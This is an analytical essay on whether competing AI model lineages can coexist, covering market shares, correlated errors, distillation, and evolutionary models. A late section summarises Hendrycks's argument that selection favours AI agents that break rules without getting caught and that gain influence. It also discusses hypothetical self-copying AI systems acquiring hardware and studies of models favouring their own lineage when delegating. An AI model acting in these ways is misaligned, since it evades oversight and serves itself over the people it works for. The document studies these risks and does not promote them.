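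Switching costs and distrust of unfamiliar suppliers could explain why customers paid so much more, but so could quality. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete a task of 50 independent steps 61% of the time, while a model that gets each step right 98% of the time will complete it 36% of the time. A model that scores slightly higher on a benchmark could therefore be worth a much higher price.

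By July 2026, closed models from the four largest American developers had only 23% of OpenRouter's tokens, so whatever protected their share in 2025 didn't last. Those developers may still keep the customers who pay most. The Toulouse School of Economics paper *How should AI be priced?* models a market where people who get little value from AI move to cheap open models, while those who get a lot stay with premium ones. In that model, the premium supplier's best response is to lower its prices for users in the middle.

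### Growth, bundles and borders

New models often gain users without any visible loss to competitors. Demirer and colleagues looked at other models' usage after several launches. New versions of Claude Sonnet took most of their usage from older versions and had little effect on usage of other developers' models. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash and xAI's Grok Code Fast 1 both became popular without an immediate drop in the usage of other models.

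This could mean that the models serve different needs, but in a growing market a lineage can also lose share because new customers choose a competitor. If one of two equal lineages won all the new business in a market growing by 10% a month, the other's share would fall from 50% to 28% in six months without any drop in its usage. A study that measures only drops in usage after a launch would miss this.

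Bundling affects which supplier new users get. Google puts Gemini on Android phones, and Microsoft sells Copilot with its office software. According to Costa, Microsoft reports more than 20 million paid Copilot seats. He thinks such bundles matter more in office software than among companies that buy models through an API, because those companies have to choose a model anyway.

Bundles protect the phone or software company more reliably than they protect the AI lineage it uses. Apple connected Siri to ChatGPT in late 2024, then announced with Google in January 2026 that a new version of Siri would be based on Gemini. Through such deals, a lineage can gain or lose a very large audience without any of those users comparing models.

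National barriers keep some suppliers from competing for the same customers. China requires companies to register public chatbots with the government, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic offers its products there. Taboga reports that Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government systems in February 2025, and the Czech government adopted a similar restriction that July. An American bill to keep federal agencies from using AI from foreign adversaries had not passed by August 2026, and it would still have let private companies use such AI.

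These rules separate services more effectively than they separate models. An American company can run DeepSeek or Kimi on its own servers without sending data to China, although it would still get any flaws in the weights.

### What would help a rare lineage recover?

A force supports stable coexistence only if it helps a lineage more when the lineage is rare than when it is common. The table shows whether each force meets this condition.

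| Force | Effect on a lineage that has become rare | Effect on coexistence |
|---|---|---|
| Economies of scale | It has fewer sales to pay for each new model | Speeds exclusion |
| Learning from users | It gets less new data than its rivals | Speeds exclusion |
| Switching costs | It keeps its remaining customers but struggles to win others | Slows exclusion |
| Multi-homing and easy switching | It can get a trial easily, and so can everyone else | Speeds change in either direction |
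| Imitation | It can catch up if its models are worse, whatever its share | Narrows gaps in quality |
| Market growth | It grows along with everyone else and needs a smaller share to break even | Slows exclusion |
| Bundling | It gains only if it has a partner with many users | Usually protects large suppliers |
| Scarce computing capacity | It may get customers whom larger rivals can't serve | Stabilizing while the shortage lasts |
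| Buyers who want a second supplier | It can compete for spending that the leader can't win | Stabilizing for one or two rivals |
| Different tasks or price levels | It can still grow in its specialty | Stabilizing while the specialty lasts |
| National barriers | It can still grow in its home market | Stabilizing between countries, not within them |

Switching costs can keep several suppliers in business for years by slowing the movement of customers, but they don't change the share each supplier eventually reaches. Suppose a lineage has 50% of the market, but after a rival improves, only 10% of customers who reconsider choose it. If switching is hard and 11% of customers reconsider each year, the lineage still has 35% after four years. If switching is easier and half of them reconsider each year, it has 12.5%. In both cases its share is falling toward 10%.

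Imitation is an equalizing force in Chesson's sense. A lineage with 2% of users and one with 40% can both copy a better rival, so imitation gives the rarer lineage no advantage. It can still matter a great deal, because more evenly matched lineages need less specialisation to coexist.

A shortage of computing capacity is more likely to keep customers spread out, because those a supplier can't serve may go elsewhere. But the supplier that runs short isn't always the leader. Moonshot, a much smaller company than OpenAI, had to pause new Kimi subscriptions within days of releasing K3 because it couldn't serve everyone. Large developers can usually buy more chips, and if they outbid smaller developers, the shortage would favour the leaders.

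National barriers should keep at least one American and one Chinese lineage in business even if customers everywhere preferred the same model. They don't protect a lineage from rivals in its own country, such as Qwen from DeepSeek or Claude from GPT. Governments could also open their markets or restrict them further.

Buyers who want an alternative give a rare lineage the most direct help. JPMorgan built its internal AI system so it could use models from several companies, and its chief data and analytics officer said the bank didn't want to be "beholden to any one model provider". If companies responsible for half of all spending each gave 10% of their budget to a second supplier, those suppliers would together get 5% of the market, however far ahead the leader was. In a $200 billion market, that is $10 billion a year, which would support one additional frontier developer but not two, given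 the $6 billion break-even point used earlier.

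## Are the surviving lineages really different from one another?

The surviving lineages differ, but less than their number suggests. When two AI models both get a question wrong, they choose the same wrong answer far more often than chance would explain, even if different companies made them. Market shares don't measure this similarity. If ten developers with equal shares all sold near-copies of one model, the effective number of lineages calculated from those shares would still be ten.

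Two models can produce similar outputs, share an ancestor or be controlled by the same company, and one kind of similarity doesn't guarantee another. Cursor's Composer 2 descends from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but SpaceX controls Composer 2. Whether AI systems can catch one another's mistakes depends most directly on how similar their outputs are.

### Family trees on Hugging Face

Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped the ancestry of the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face. When a model's label named its base model, they recorded the two as child and parent. They measured family resemblance only among fine-tuned models, leaving out merges, which have more than one parent, and adapters and compressed copies, which seldom have derivatives of their own.

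They then compared the models' metadata, the short labels that list a model's licence, languages, task and software. They counted the terms in each label, gave less weight to terms common across labels, and scored how closely two labels matched. Models in the same tree matched better than random pairs. But "siblings" fine-tuned from the same parent matched each other better, on average, than they matched the parent.

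Random changes would make siblings less like each other than like their parent. Suppose a parent has ten traits and each child changes three of them at random. Each child shares seven traits with the parent, but two siblings share only about five. If both children instead change the same three traits in the same way, they share all ten with each other but only seven with the parent.

Laufer and colleagues found that most changes went in a consistent direction. Derivatives tended to drop other languages in favour of English, and to replace restrictive licences such as Llama's with permissive ones, sometimes perhaps in breach of the original terms. Their documentation became shorter and more standardised. Laufer and colleagues suggest that market demand and developers' habits lead unrelated people to make the same changes.

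Some of the resemblance probably comes from fine-tuning software, since about 30% of derivatives have documentation marked as automatically generated. Two models with identical labels could also answer the same question differently, so the study is better evidence of what developers do with open models than of whether the models behave alike.

The trees also miss some family ties. Two sizes of Qwen1.5 count as separate families if neither has the other recorded as its parent.

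Cebrian (2026), in *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families*, used the same data to trace vision-language models, which can take images as well as text. Just 50 of the 22,928 models fine-tuned from a text-only parent were vision-language models. Of the 1,063 fine-tuned vision-language models, 94.5% had a parent that could already handle images.

Three parent models accounted for 48.9% of recorded fine-tunes between vision-language models. Biologists call this a founder effect. A population started by a few individuals carries only their traits, including any defects. A flaw in a popular base model could pass to hundreds of derivatives made by unconnected developers. Qwen's 69% share of new derivatives in early 2026 creates the same risk on a larger scale.

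The founders may be less separate than they appear in the records. About 60% of vision-language models have no recorded parent, but many such models contain an existing text model. For example, the second most prolific founder, a version of LLaVA, contains Mistral 7B.

### The same wrong answers

Developers of closed models don't publish their models' lineage, so researchers compare the models' mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked at random. In a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, they chose the same wrong option 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

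Sharing a developer made surprisingly little difference, raising agreement by about 2 percentage points in the set of 71 models. Accuracy mattered more. Two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate than average are estimated to agree about 13 points more often than an average pair.

Palmyra X V3, from the company Writer, may be related to Google's text-unicorn model. The two gave the same wrong answer to more than 99.8% of the questions they both missed. Kim and colleagues knew of no public statement linking them.

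Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market in which each firm interviews the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms chose independently at random, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm instead ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, but an applicant whom one model underrates is unlikely to find a firm whose model rates them higher.

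Models can also agree on wrong answers because of the test itself. Some wrong options are more tempting than others, and human students would presumably tend to pick them too. If the answer key is wrong, every model that gives the true answer is marked as making the same mistake. This problem gets worse as models improve, because errors in the key make up a larger share of their apparent errors.

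Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much two models agree beyond what their accuracy would lead one to expect:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

In the simplest version, two models agree when both are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is (0.91 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.5. The full measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for how confident each model is.

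One study sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model only with other developers' models in the same band. Mistakes were more alike among the more accurate models. Preliminary checks suggested that harder questions explained little of this trend, but the comparison can't rule out shared errors in the answer keys or copying between companies as causes.

This similarity also affects how well one model can supervise another. When Goel and colleagues had models mark other models' written answers, the judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after the researchers adjusted for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model scored higher on the multiple-choice version of the test, 51% to 41%.

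### Does another lineage give a second opinion?

Several studies from 2026 compare how strongly errors correlate within a lineage, or within a single model asked repeatedly, with how strongly they correlate between developers. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models on a mixture of benchmarks. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) covers reasoning problems, *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) covers prediction-market questions, and *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) covers rough numerical estimates. A correlation of 1 means the errors rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

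| Source | Closer relatives | Correlation | Different lineages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | Models from one family | 0.53 | 0.46 |
| *LLMs as a Jury* | One model asked repeatedly | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* | Claude models, events after training | 0.75 | 0.53 (Claude and Qwen) |
| *Shared Item-Level Error* | One small model asked repeatedly | 0.91 | 0.59 |

Switching to a different lineage lowered the correlation between errors in every case, by 13% to 35%, but the errors were still far from independent.

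The surviving lineages' errors are probably less independent of one another than people's errors are. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters. The human range comes from earlier research, though, and the correlations depend on which questions are used, because even forecasters who have never met will make the same error when an event surprises everyone.

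Some rival models seem nearly independent. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compared ten models on 62 tasks and found a correlation of only 0.12 between Claude and Gemini, while one cluster of models had an average correlation of 0.90. But *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) found that a Gemma model and a Qwen model had more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. Neither result can be generalised, because each test covered so few models. Anyone who wants an independent check should test the particular pair rather than assume that models from different brands are independent.

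Models can all fail on the same questions even when the average correlation between them is low. Chen gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 developers, and all 67 failed on the same 17 problems, or 5.2%. A standard statistical model based on the correlations between pairs of models predicted that all would fail on only about 2.1%. Seventeen is a small number, and a few of the problems may have been faulty. But when every model gets a question wrong, neither voting nor choosing among their answers can produce the right one.

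### Rivers of time

Most uses of a chatbot don't have one correct answer. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a metaphor about time, and collected 50 responses from each model to each request. They converted the responses into lists of numbers that represent meaning, then compared the lists. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, where 1 is identical. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o used some of the same phrases when describing a line of iPhone cases.

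For comparison, responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that this baseline is far too easy to beat, because any two sensible answers to the same request will share a topic and format. They found that answers to the same request scored about 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, as when one compares time to a river and another to a thief.

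The convergence still appeared under this stricter comparison. Pairs in the original data had a similarity above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas. But nobody has measured how similar people's answers to the same requests would be. In Schaeffer and colleagues' test, 80.5% of responses compared time to a river, a metaphor people have used since Heraclitus.

Models that give similar answers may not be more likely to fail together. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) compared 38 models' open-ended responses, then checked which pairs failed together on ten unrelated benchmarks. Shared failure, corrected for chance, was almost the same for the pairs whose answers were closest in meaning (0.141) as for the pairs whose answers were furthest apart (0.139).

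Another measure worked better. Tieman and Markou ran pairs of responses through a file-compression program, which saves more space when patterns in one text recur in the other. They adjusted for character frequency so the measure mostly reflected the order of the text. Shared failure fell from 0.167 among the closest pairs to 0.086 among the most distant. They interpret this as a sign of how similar the processes behind the texts are, but the study shows only an association, and common training data could cause both the patterns and the failures.

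It is also unclear whether the lineages are converging over time. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found that models became less alike on three measures between 2024 and 2026, while each became more repetitive. Their answers were similar in content, but the models had distinct habits, especially in how they opened and closed a response. This is compatible with what Goel and colleagues found, since models could develop more distinctive styles while their factual mistakes grew more alike.

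### Copying between lineages

Distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, can connect lineages that share no weights. DeepSeek did this openly when it trained a Llama model on R1's answers. Developers may also distill a competitor's model without permission.

In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed over 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. It said the companies were targeting Claude's strongest skills, such as coding and using software tools.

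Some replies accused Anthropic of hypocrisy. Elon Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, pointed to its record on training data. Anthropic had agreed in 2025 to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated copies of their books. Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, doubted that DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have made much difference to its models. That objection is weaker for MiniMax, which had nearly ninety times as many exchanges. But the number of exchanges doesn't show how much of a model's ability came from copying.

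Distillation can help a weaker lineage survive while making it less useful as a check on the stronger one. Suppose Claude answers 90% of questions correctly and a follower answers 70% correctly, with independent errors. The follower then learns to copy Claude's answers on a random half of the questions. Its overall accuracy rises to 80%, which makes it a stronger competitor. But its accuracy on the questions Claude gets wrong falls from 70% to 35%, because it now repeats all of Claude's mistakes on the half it copied.

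Developers can avoid some of this by filtering what they copy. If they keep only code that passes its tests, for instance, many of the original model's mistakes never reach the follower. Filtering is harder for advice or judgement, because no test can settle which answers are right.

A follower that relies on copying also needs its rival to survive. If the leading lineage disappeared, or its developer hid more of what it produced, the follower would have to find its own improvements. The two could therefore coexist for years without showing that either could persist alone.

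### Shared chips, clouds and investors

Lineages can also depend on the same suppliers. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the advanced chips that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design for AI, so a war or earthquake in Taiwan could hold back almost every frontier developer at once. This risk wouldn't show up in market shares, since the lineages might all shrink together.

The developers also have investors in common. After OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Microsoft owned about 27% of it. The next month Microsoft agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, which promised to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft. Google has held about 14% of Anthropic, its competitor, and rents it computing power.

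A stake like Google's falls well short of control because it came without voting rights. Cloud companies have more direct power over developers, since they could refuse to supply the computers a lineage runs on. But they would lose a major customer by doing so, and a developer that rents from several clouds can survive losing one.

If developers buy data from the same suppliers, their models might become more alike. *Beyond "AI Language"* (2026) describes GPT, Claude, Gemini and others moving from formal prose in 2024 to a more direct, argumentative style in 2026. It suggests that developers may have bought text from the same companies, though they could also have been responding to the same user complaints.

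### Adjusting the count

The effective number of lineages can take likeness into account:

D = 1 / Σᵢ Σⱼ pᵢpⱼzᵢⱼ

Here pᵢ is lineage i's share of usage, as a fraction, and zᵢⱼ is how alike lineages i and j are, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical). Each lineage has a likeness of 1 to itself. If different lineages have nothing in common, D is the ordinary effective number. The formula is closely related to Rao's quadratic entropy, Q, which Schaeffer and colleagues use to measure the average difference between responses. If we compute Q for lineages instead, defining difference as 1 − z, then D = 1/(1 − Q).

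For three equal lineages with the same likeness z between every pair, D is 3/(1 + 2z). The likeness values in this table are invented.

| Likeness between lineages A, B and C | Adjusted number |
|---|---|
| 0 for every pair | 3 |
| 0.5 for every pair | 1.5 |
| 0.8 for every pair | 1.15 |
| 0.8 for A and B, 0.2 for the other pairs | 1.67 |

In the last row, the change in the adjusted number depends heavily on which lineage disappears. If B closes and the other two end up with half the market each, the number is still 1.67, so B was adding nothing to it. If C closes instead, the number falls to 1.11. The ordinary effective number would fall from 3 to 2 in both cases.

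The same formula gives the number of independent opinions a panel is worth if z is the correlation between errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that a panel of nine AI judges was worth only 2.2 to 2.5 independent ones. With the correlations from *LLMs as a Jury*, three lineages would be worth about 1.5 independent opinions, compared with 1.3 for one model asked three times.

The result depends heavily on how one measures similarity. If three equal lineages had a similarity of 0.8 on Jiang and colleagues' scale, using 0.8 directly as z would make them count as 1.15 lineages. But different ideas already score about 0.7 on that scale. Treating 0.7 as zero similarity lowers z to 0.33, and the three then count as 1.8 lineages.

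Shared control should be counted separately. Three equal lineages with separate owners count as 3, however similar their answers are. If one owner bought another, the count would fall to 1.8.

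## Does competition for customers resemble competition among self-copying AI systems?

In both kinds of competition, a lineage that grows faster than its rivals gains share, but the causes of growth differ. Claude and Qwen spread today when people choose them, and they run on hardware that companies own. A self-copying AI system would spread by getting hold of hardware and running more copies of itself. AI agents that shop on people's behalf fall somewhere in between. Experiments with them suggest that some of the forces now keeping customers spread across competing AI systems would weaken if agents did the choosing.

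### What gets copied, and who decides

Developers already copy AI systems in two ways. Anthropic loads the same weights onto more servers when more people use Claude, and a developer building a successor reuses some combination of the old model's weights, training data and methods.

| | AI market, 2023–2026 | Self-copying AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Unit of copying | Weights on more servers; weights, data and methods in successors | The running system, perhaps with changes it has made to itself |
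| Who decides | Customers, and the companies that own the weights and hardware | The AI systems, as far as they control money and hardware |
| Limiting resource | Customers' spending and attention | Chips, electricity and the money to rent them |
| Inheritance | Often partial, as when new weights learn from old data | Complete for exact copies, partial for redesigned ones |
| Death | The developer stops making successors, or the last users leave | No copy is running, though someone could restart a stored one |

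A lineage's share also means something different in each kind of competition. Claude's market share is its share of customer spending, and Anthropic receives that money and decides how to use it. A self-copying lineage's share would be the hardware it controls, and it could use the earnings from that hardware to get more.

A rare lineage can grow faster by attracting customers than by copying itself. MiMo-V2-Flash could gain users quickly on OpenRouter soon after its release because customers who had never used it could all choose it at once. A self-copying lineage with 1% of the hardware would have only about 1% of the income to expand with, unless an outsider financed it. An early lead would therefore be much harder to overturn among self-copying systems.

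### When does selection act on models?

In *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, Dalla Riva (2026) works out when evolutionary theory applies to AI models. The theory treats a finished model with fixed weights as the organism and its training as development. A "model-lineage population" is a finite set of lineages that developers have deployed or are still working on, any of which can become the parent of later models through shared weights, fine-tuning, distillation or retraining. The definition applies only while the mix of tasks stays roughly constant.

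Dalla Riva gives four conditions for selection to act on such a population. The right-hand column compares them with the market described in earlier sections.

| Condition | Does the market meet it? |
|---|---|
| Descendants inherit much of their structure from their parents | Yes for derivatives. Probably for closed lineages, though outsiders can't see how much a new GPT takes from the last one |
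| Lineages differ in ways their descendants inherit | Yes, though they share many errors |
| More successful lineages are likelier to have descendants | Partly. Developers build on Qwen because it works well, but they can't copy Claude's weights however well it sells, and Meta neglected Llama while it was still popular |
| Success depends on the whole model's performance across its tasks | Partly. Price, bundling, content rules and national borders matter too |

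So selection in a loose sense probably does act on AI models. Using the standard equations of population genetics requires stronger assumptions. One is that a lineage's fitness (its expected success in leaving descendants) depends on its performance and not on how common it is. If xᵢ is lineage i's share, Fᵢ its fitness and F̄ the average fitness, its share in the next generation is

xᵢ′ = xᵢFᵢ / F̄

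apart from changes introduced in copying. The ratio between two lineages' shares then changes by the same factor every generation, whether the weaker one has 50% or 1%, so a lineage gains no advantage from being rare. These equations can't settle whether AI lineages will coexist, because they assume away the recovery from rarity that stable coexistence needs. Economies of scale and demand for a second supplier also break the assumption in the real market. Dalla Riva acknowledges that the assumptions fit small laboratory models better than commercial ones.

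Even where the equations hold, they describe selection among "encodings", meaning which situations a model responds to differently. They don't predict how many companies or brands survive, since separately owned lineages could all persist with the same encoding.

Dalla Riva also bred populations of very small language models trained on computer code. Each model inherited a trait that set how much of its training code kept its brackets, and selection favoured models that could tell properly bracketed code from scrambled code. The trait's average rose from 0.47 to 0.89 in 25 generations, on a scale from 0 to 1, because Dalla Riva had chosen a test that rewarded it. In the market, selection depends on users and benchmarks, and different users or benchmarks could make different models spread.

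### Hanson's thousand clans

In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson describes in detail a competitive economy of copied minds. He assumes that engineers learn to scan a human brain and run it as software, called an em, that has the original person's skills and habits. All the copies of one person form a clan. Hanson expects whoever has the legal right to copy an em to do so whenever its work is worth a few times the cost of its hardware.

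Robin Hanson predicts that once ems (emulations of human brains) made from about 1,000 people compete for jobs, nearly all wages will fall to within a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Most wages would then go to the 1,000 most productive clans, each consisting of copies of one person. In MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he put it slightly differently, saying that most ems would be copies of "the best few hundred humans".

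Low margins make small differences in productivity matter more. Suppose an em's hardware costs $1 an hour, and competition has lowered the price of a task until ems from the best clan earn $1.10 an hour. Ems from a clan that works 15% more slowly earn about $0.94 and can't pay for their hardware. In today's market, by contrast, customers have often paid several times more for one model than for another that is nearly as good.

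Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World* reports that Hanson thinks up to a thousand scanned brains would supply all the variety needed in an economy of brain emulations, or "ems". Each scanned brain would be copied many times to form a clan. A thousand clans is few for an economy with billions or trillions of workers, but it is about a hundred times the number of AI lineages competing now. The variety lasts partly because Hanson assumes nobody can usefully redesign an em beyond small tweaks, so a great surgeon's clan can't simply acquire a great programmer's talents. OpenAI can train GPT for both surgery questions and programming, so the same competition would probably leave fewer AI lineages than em clans.

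Hanson's argument about substitutes supports the same conclusion. He told MIT IDE that when machines are very different from people, each can keep many jobs it does better. But ems (emulated human brains) resemble humans so closely that an em that is better at some jobs is probably better at most. If AI lineages are as alike as their shared errors suggest, a lineage that is best at some tasks might also be best at most.

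In his scenario, members of the 1,000 leading clans also know one another well and discriminate against members of less common clans, so a clan that became rare would find it harder to recover.

A 2016 review at Econlib objects that Hanson reasons from how ordinary humans behave, even though ems would be copies of only a tiny, carefully selected group. It suggests that most ems would be copies of the most "robot-like" people. If employers select for obedience and tolerance of long hours, a thousand clans might be much less varied than a thousand random people.

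The forecast also assumes competitive markets with little regulation. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could limit copying, but thinks it would require surveillance that is hard to manage.

### Hendrycks on selection for influence

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, Hendrycks (2023) focuses more on what AI lineages become than on how many survive. He argues that AI systems vary, that later versions keep features of earlier ones, and that some versions spread more than others, so competition should favour systems that gain influence, even when this is bad for people. He calls such systems selfish, though they need not have feelings or malice. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of an AI that helps people build more intelligent successors that happen to be harder for humans to understand.

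Suppose one company tells its AI agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. Hendrycks expects the second agent to do better overall, because it can do everything the first can and also break the law when that helps. Less scrupulous companies then expand, or their competitors copy them. As people get used to agents that seldom need correcting, they check them less and give them vaguer goals, more money and control over other AIs.

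He emphasises that evolution depends on the number of generations, not on elapsed time. A lineage that starts with 1% of the population and is 10% fitter than its only rival equals that rival in size after ln 99 / ln 1.1, or about 48, generations. That takes about 24 years if each generation is a new commercial release every six months, but about seven weeks if AI systems modify and copy themselves daily.

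The argument doesn't imply any particular number of survivors. Hendrycks describes a world where competition among lineages with many varied designs creates the danger. He contrasts it with an optimistic story, which he considers highly improbable, in which one well-meaning developer, "OpenMind", dominates AI and its researchers' intentions shape nearly every system. In that story, the dominance of one lineage protects people from selection. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants several lineages to check one another, because they would be safer than one only if they caught one another's bad behaviour faster than competition rewarded it.

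But an agent that gains g by breaking a rule and loses L if caught benefits on average only when its chance of being caught is below g/L. With a gain of $10,000 and a penalty of $1 million, that limit is 1%. The argument is strongest where detection is rare or penalties are small, and governments can change both.

| Account | What survives | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Dalla Riva's population equations | The best encoding that copying and modification can reach, plus close variants, with any number of owners | Fitness doesn't depend on how common a lineage is, and the tasks stay much the same |
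| Hanson | A few hundred to 1,000 clans with most of the income | Copying is cheap, nobody can redesign minds much, and regulation is light |
| Hendrycks | No definite number, but survivors increasingly good at gaining influence | Competition rewards weaker constraints, and institutions don't stop it |

### AI agents as customers

AI agents can already choose products without controlling any resources of their own. Most tests of these agents have used simulated markets, where researchers can change one feature at a time.

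Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, had 50 AI agents choose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 simulated days. The agents ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini. On the first day, all three lineages had the same favourite carrier, which received up to 76% of requests. At a 76% share, the effective number of carriers is at most about 1.7.

The concentration partly faded because the favourite carrier ran out of trucks and raised its prices. A carrier whose demand was twice its capacity raised its price by 10% a day, up to a ceiling. Agents then tried cheaper carriers, including new ones with no customer ratings. Showing agents how much capacity each carrier had left cut concentration by a third. Splitting the agents among GPT, Claude and Gemini had no clearly detectable effect.

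This supports the earlier suggestion that scarce computing capacity helps smaller AI lineages, and the effect doesn't depend on human buyers. But scarcity would protect them less if the leading developer could rent more chips whenever demand rose, whereas the carriers in the simulation couldn't buy more trucks.

Shopping agents differ more in what they choose. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop and asked agents to pick one of eight similar products for a typical person. Claude Sonnet 4 chose a particular Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The agents never chose some brands of stapler.

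A software update to an AI shopping agent could also change all its purchases at once, whereas millions of human shoppers seldom change their habits on the same day. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the agent switched from favouring the bottom row of products to the top row, and sellers' market shares changed substantially.

Agents do respond to price and quality. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, found that prices, ratings and psychological nudges all had large, predictable effects on their choices. Other influences have less to do with the product:

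- In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), agents usually accepted the first offer they received and often chose the second or third at most 7% of the time, so sellers could gain more by answering quickly than by improving their product.
- *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) tested 12 models and found that agents favoured some sources even when the items on offer met the same requirements.
- *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) measured how much extra a seller could charge by adding marketing cues. The agents' weaknesses were partly shared across models but didn't simply match those of human shoppers.

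### When agents choose other models

*DecisionBench* (Gao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest experiment to a market in which AI systems deploy one another. The researchers gave each of 11 models from seven developers a set of long tasks and let it delegate parts of them to the other ten. They then compared how often each model delegated to one from the same developer with how often it would have done so by choosing at random.

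| Model delegating the work | Same-developer choices, relative to chance | Delegations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 3.65 times | 52 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.85 times | 27 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 1.53 times | 594 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.48 times | 594 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.70 times | Not given |

Anthropic's models showed no preference either way. When models delegated to another developer, Anthropic and Google got a disproportionate share of the work. The highest ratio comes from only 52 delegations, and Gao and colleagues ran each setting once, so the exact numbers could easily change in a rerun.

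The agents weren't good at choosing, either. When they saw only the other models' names, they picked the one with the best record on the relevant skill 14.2% of the time, barely better than the roughly 10% expected from choosing at random. Letting them look up each model's record raised this to 29.5%. When the agents had little information about quality, a well-known name probably influenced their choices a lot.

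Models also tend to favour their own lineage when they judge work. In *Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (2026), each of the four AI judges favoured its own model family most, though GPT-5 did so much less than the others. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found more mixed results. Models consistently preferred résumés they had written to human ones, but they differed in how they treated résumés from rival models. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) found that GPT-4o associated its own name with positive words in ChatGPT but not through the API, possibly because the API version could not identify which model it was. Developers may therefore be able to switch some of this bias on or off.

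Self-preference doesn't necessarily let the largest lineage take over. Suppose there are two lineages, and the model that receives a task also hands out the next one. If lineage A has share p, A's models choose A with probability a, and B's models choose A with probability b, then A's next share is

p′ = ap + b(1 − p)

If each lineage chooses itself 70% of the time, a 90:10 split becomes 66:34 after one round and keeps moving towards 50:50. If lineage A chooses itself 70% of the time but lineage B chooses each equally often, A's share settles at 62.5%. The smaller lineage survives because the larger one keeps sending it some work. If every model chose only its own lineage, the original split would never change.

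A self-copying lineage would get no such help from its rivals. The result also depends on a and b staying fixed. If agents increasingly chose whatever was already popular, a small lead could still grow into dominance.

### Which stabilizers need human buyers?

Variety of taste seems the most vulnerable. Human customers disagree about tone, style and what counts as a good answer, which gives smaller lineages a chance to win some of them. If three AI lineages did most of the choosing, sellers would mainly need to satisfy three sets of preferences. Agents that learned their owners' tastes could preserve some of the variety, but the agents in Allouah and colleagues' main tests were shopping for a "typical person".

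Brand would probably matter less through buyers' habits and more through preferences that models absorb in training. An agent could retest suppliers every day and rewrite the software that ties a company to one of them, so switching costs should fall and protect established lineages less. Favouritism based on names could remain, which would tend to help lineages that were already famous.

A rule requiring a second supplier can work without a human making each purchase. JPMorgan could instruct an agent to send 10% of its work to a different lineage, just as it could instruct an employee. The rule would stop working only if JPMorgan dropped it or the agent could ignore it.

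Antitrust law depends on governments and courts more than on buyers. It can stop a leading company from buying its rivals or signing certain exclusive contracts, but it generally allows a company to win by having a better product. Enforcement would get harder if a lineage ran on rented servers under many owners' names, because it would be less clear whom to sue.

### Buyers and institutions could remain in charge

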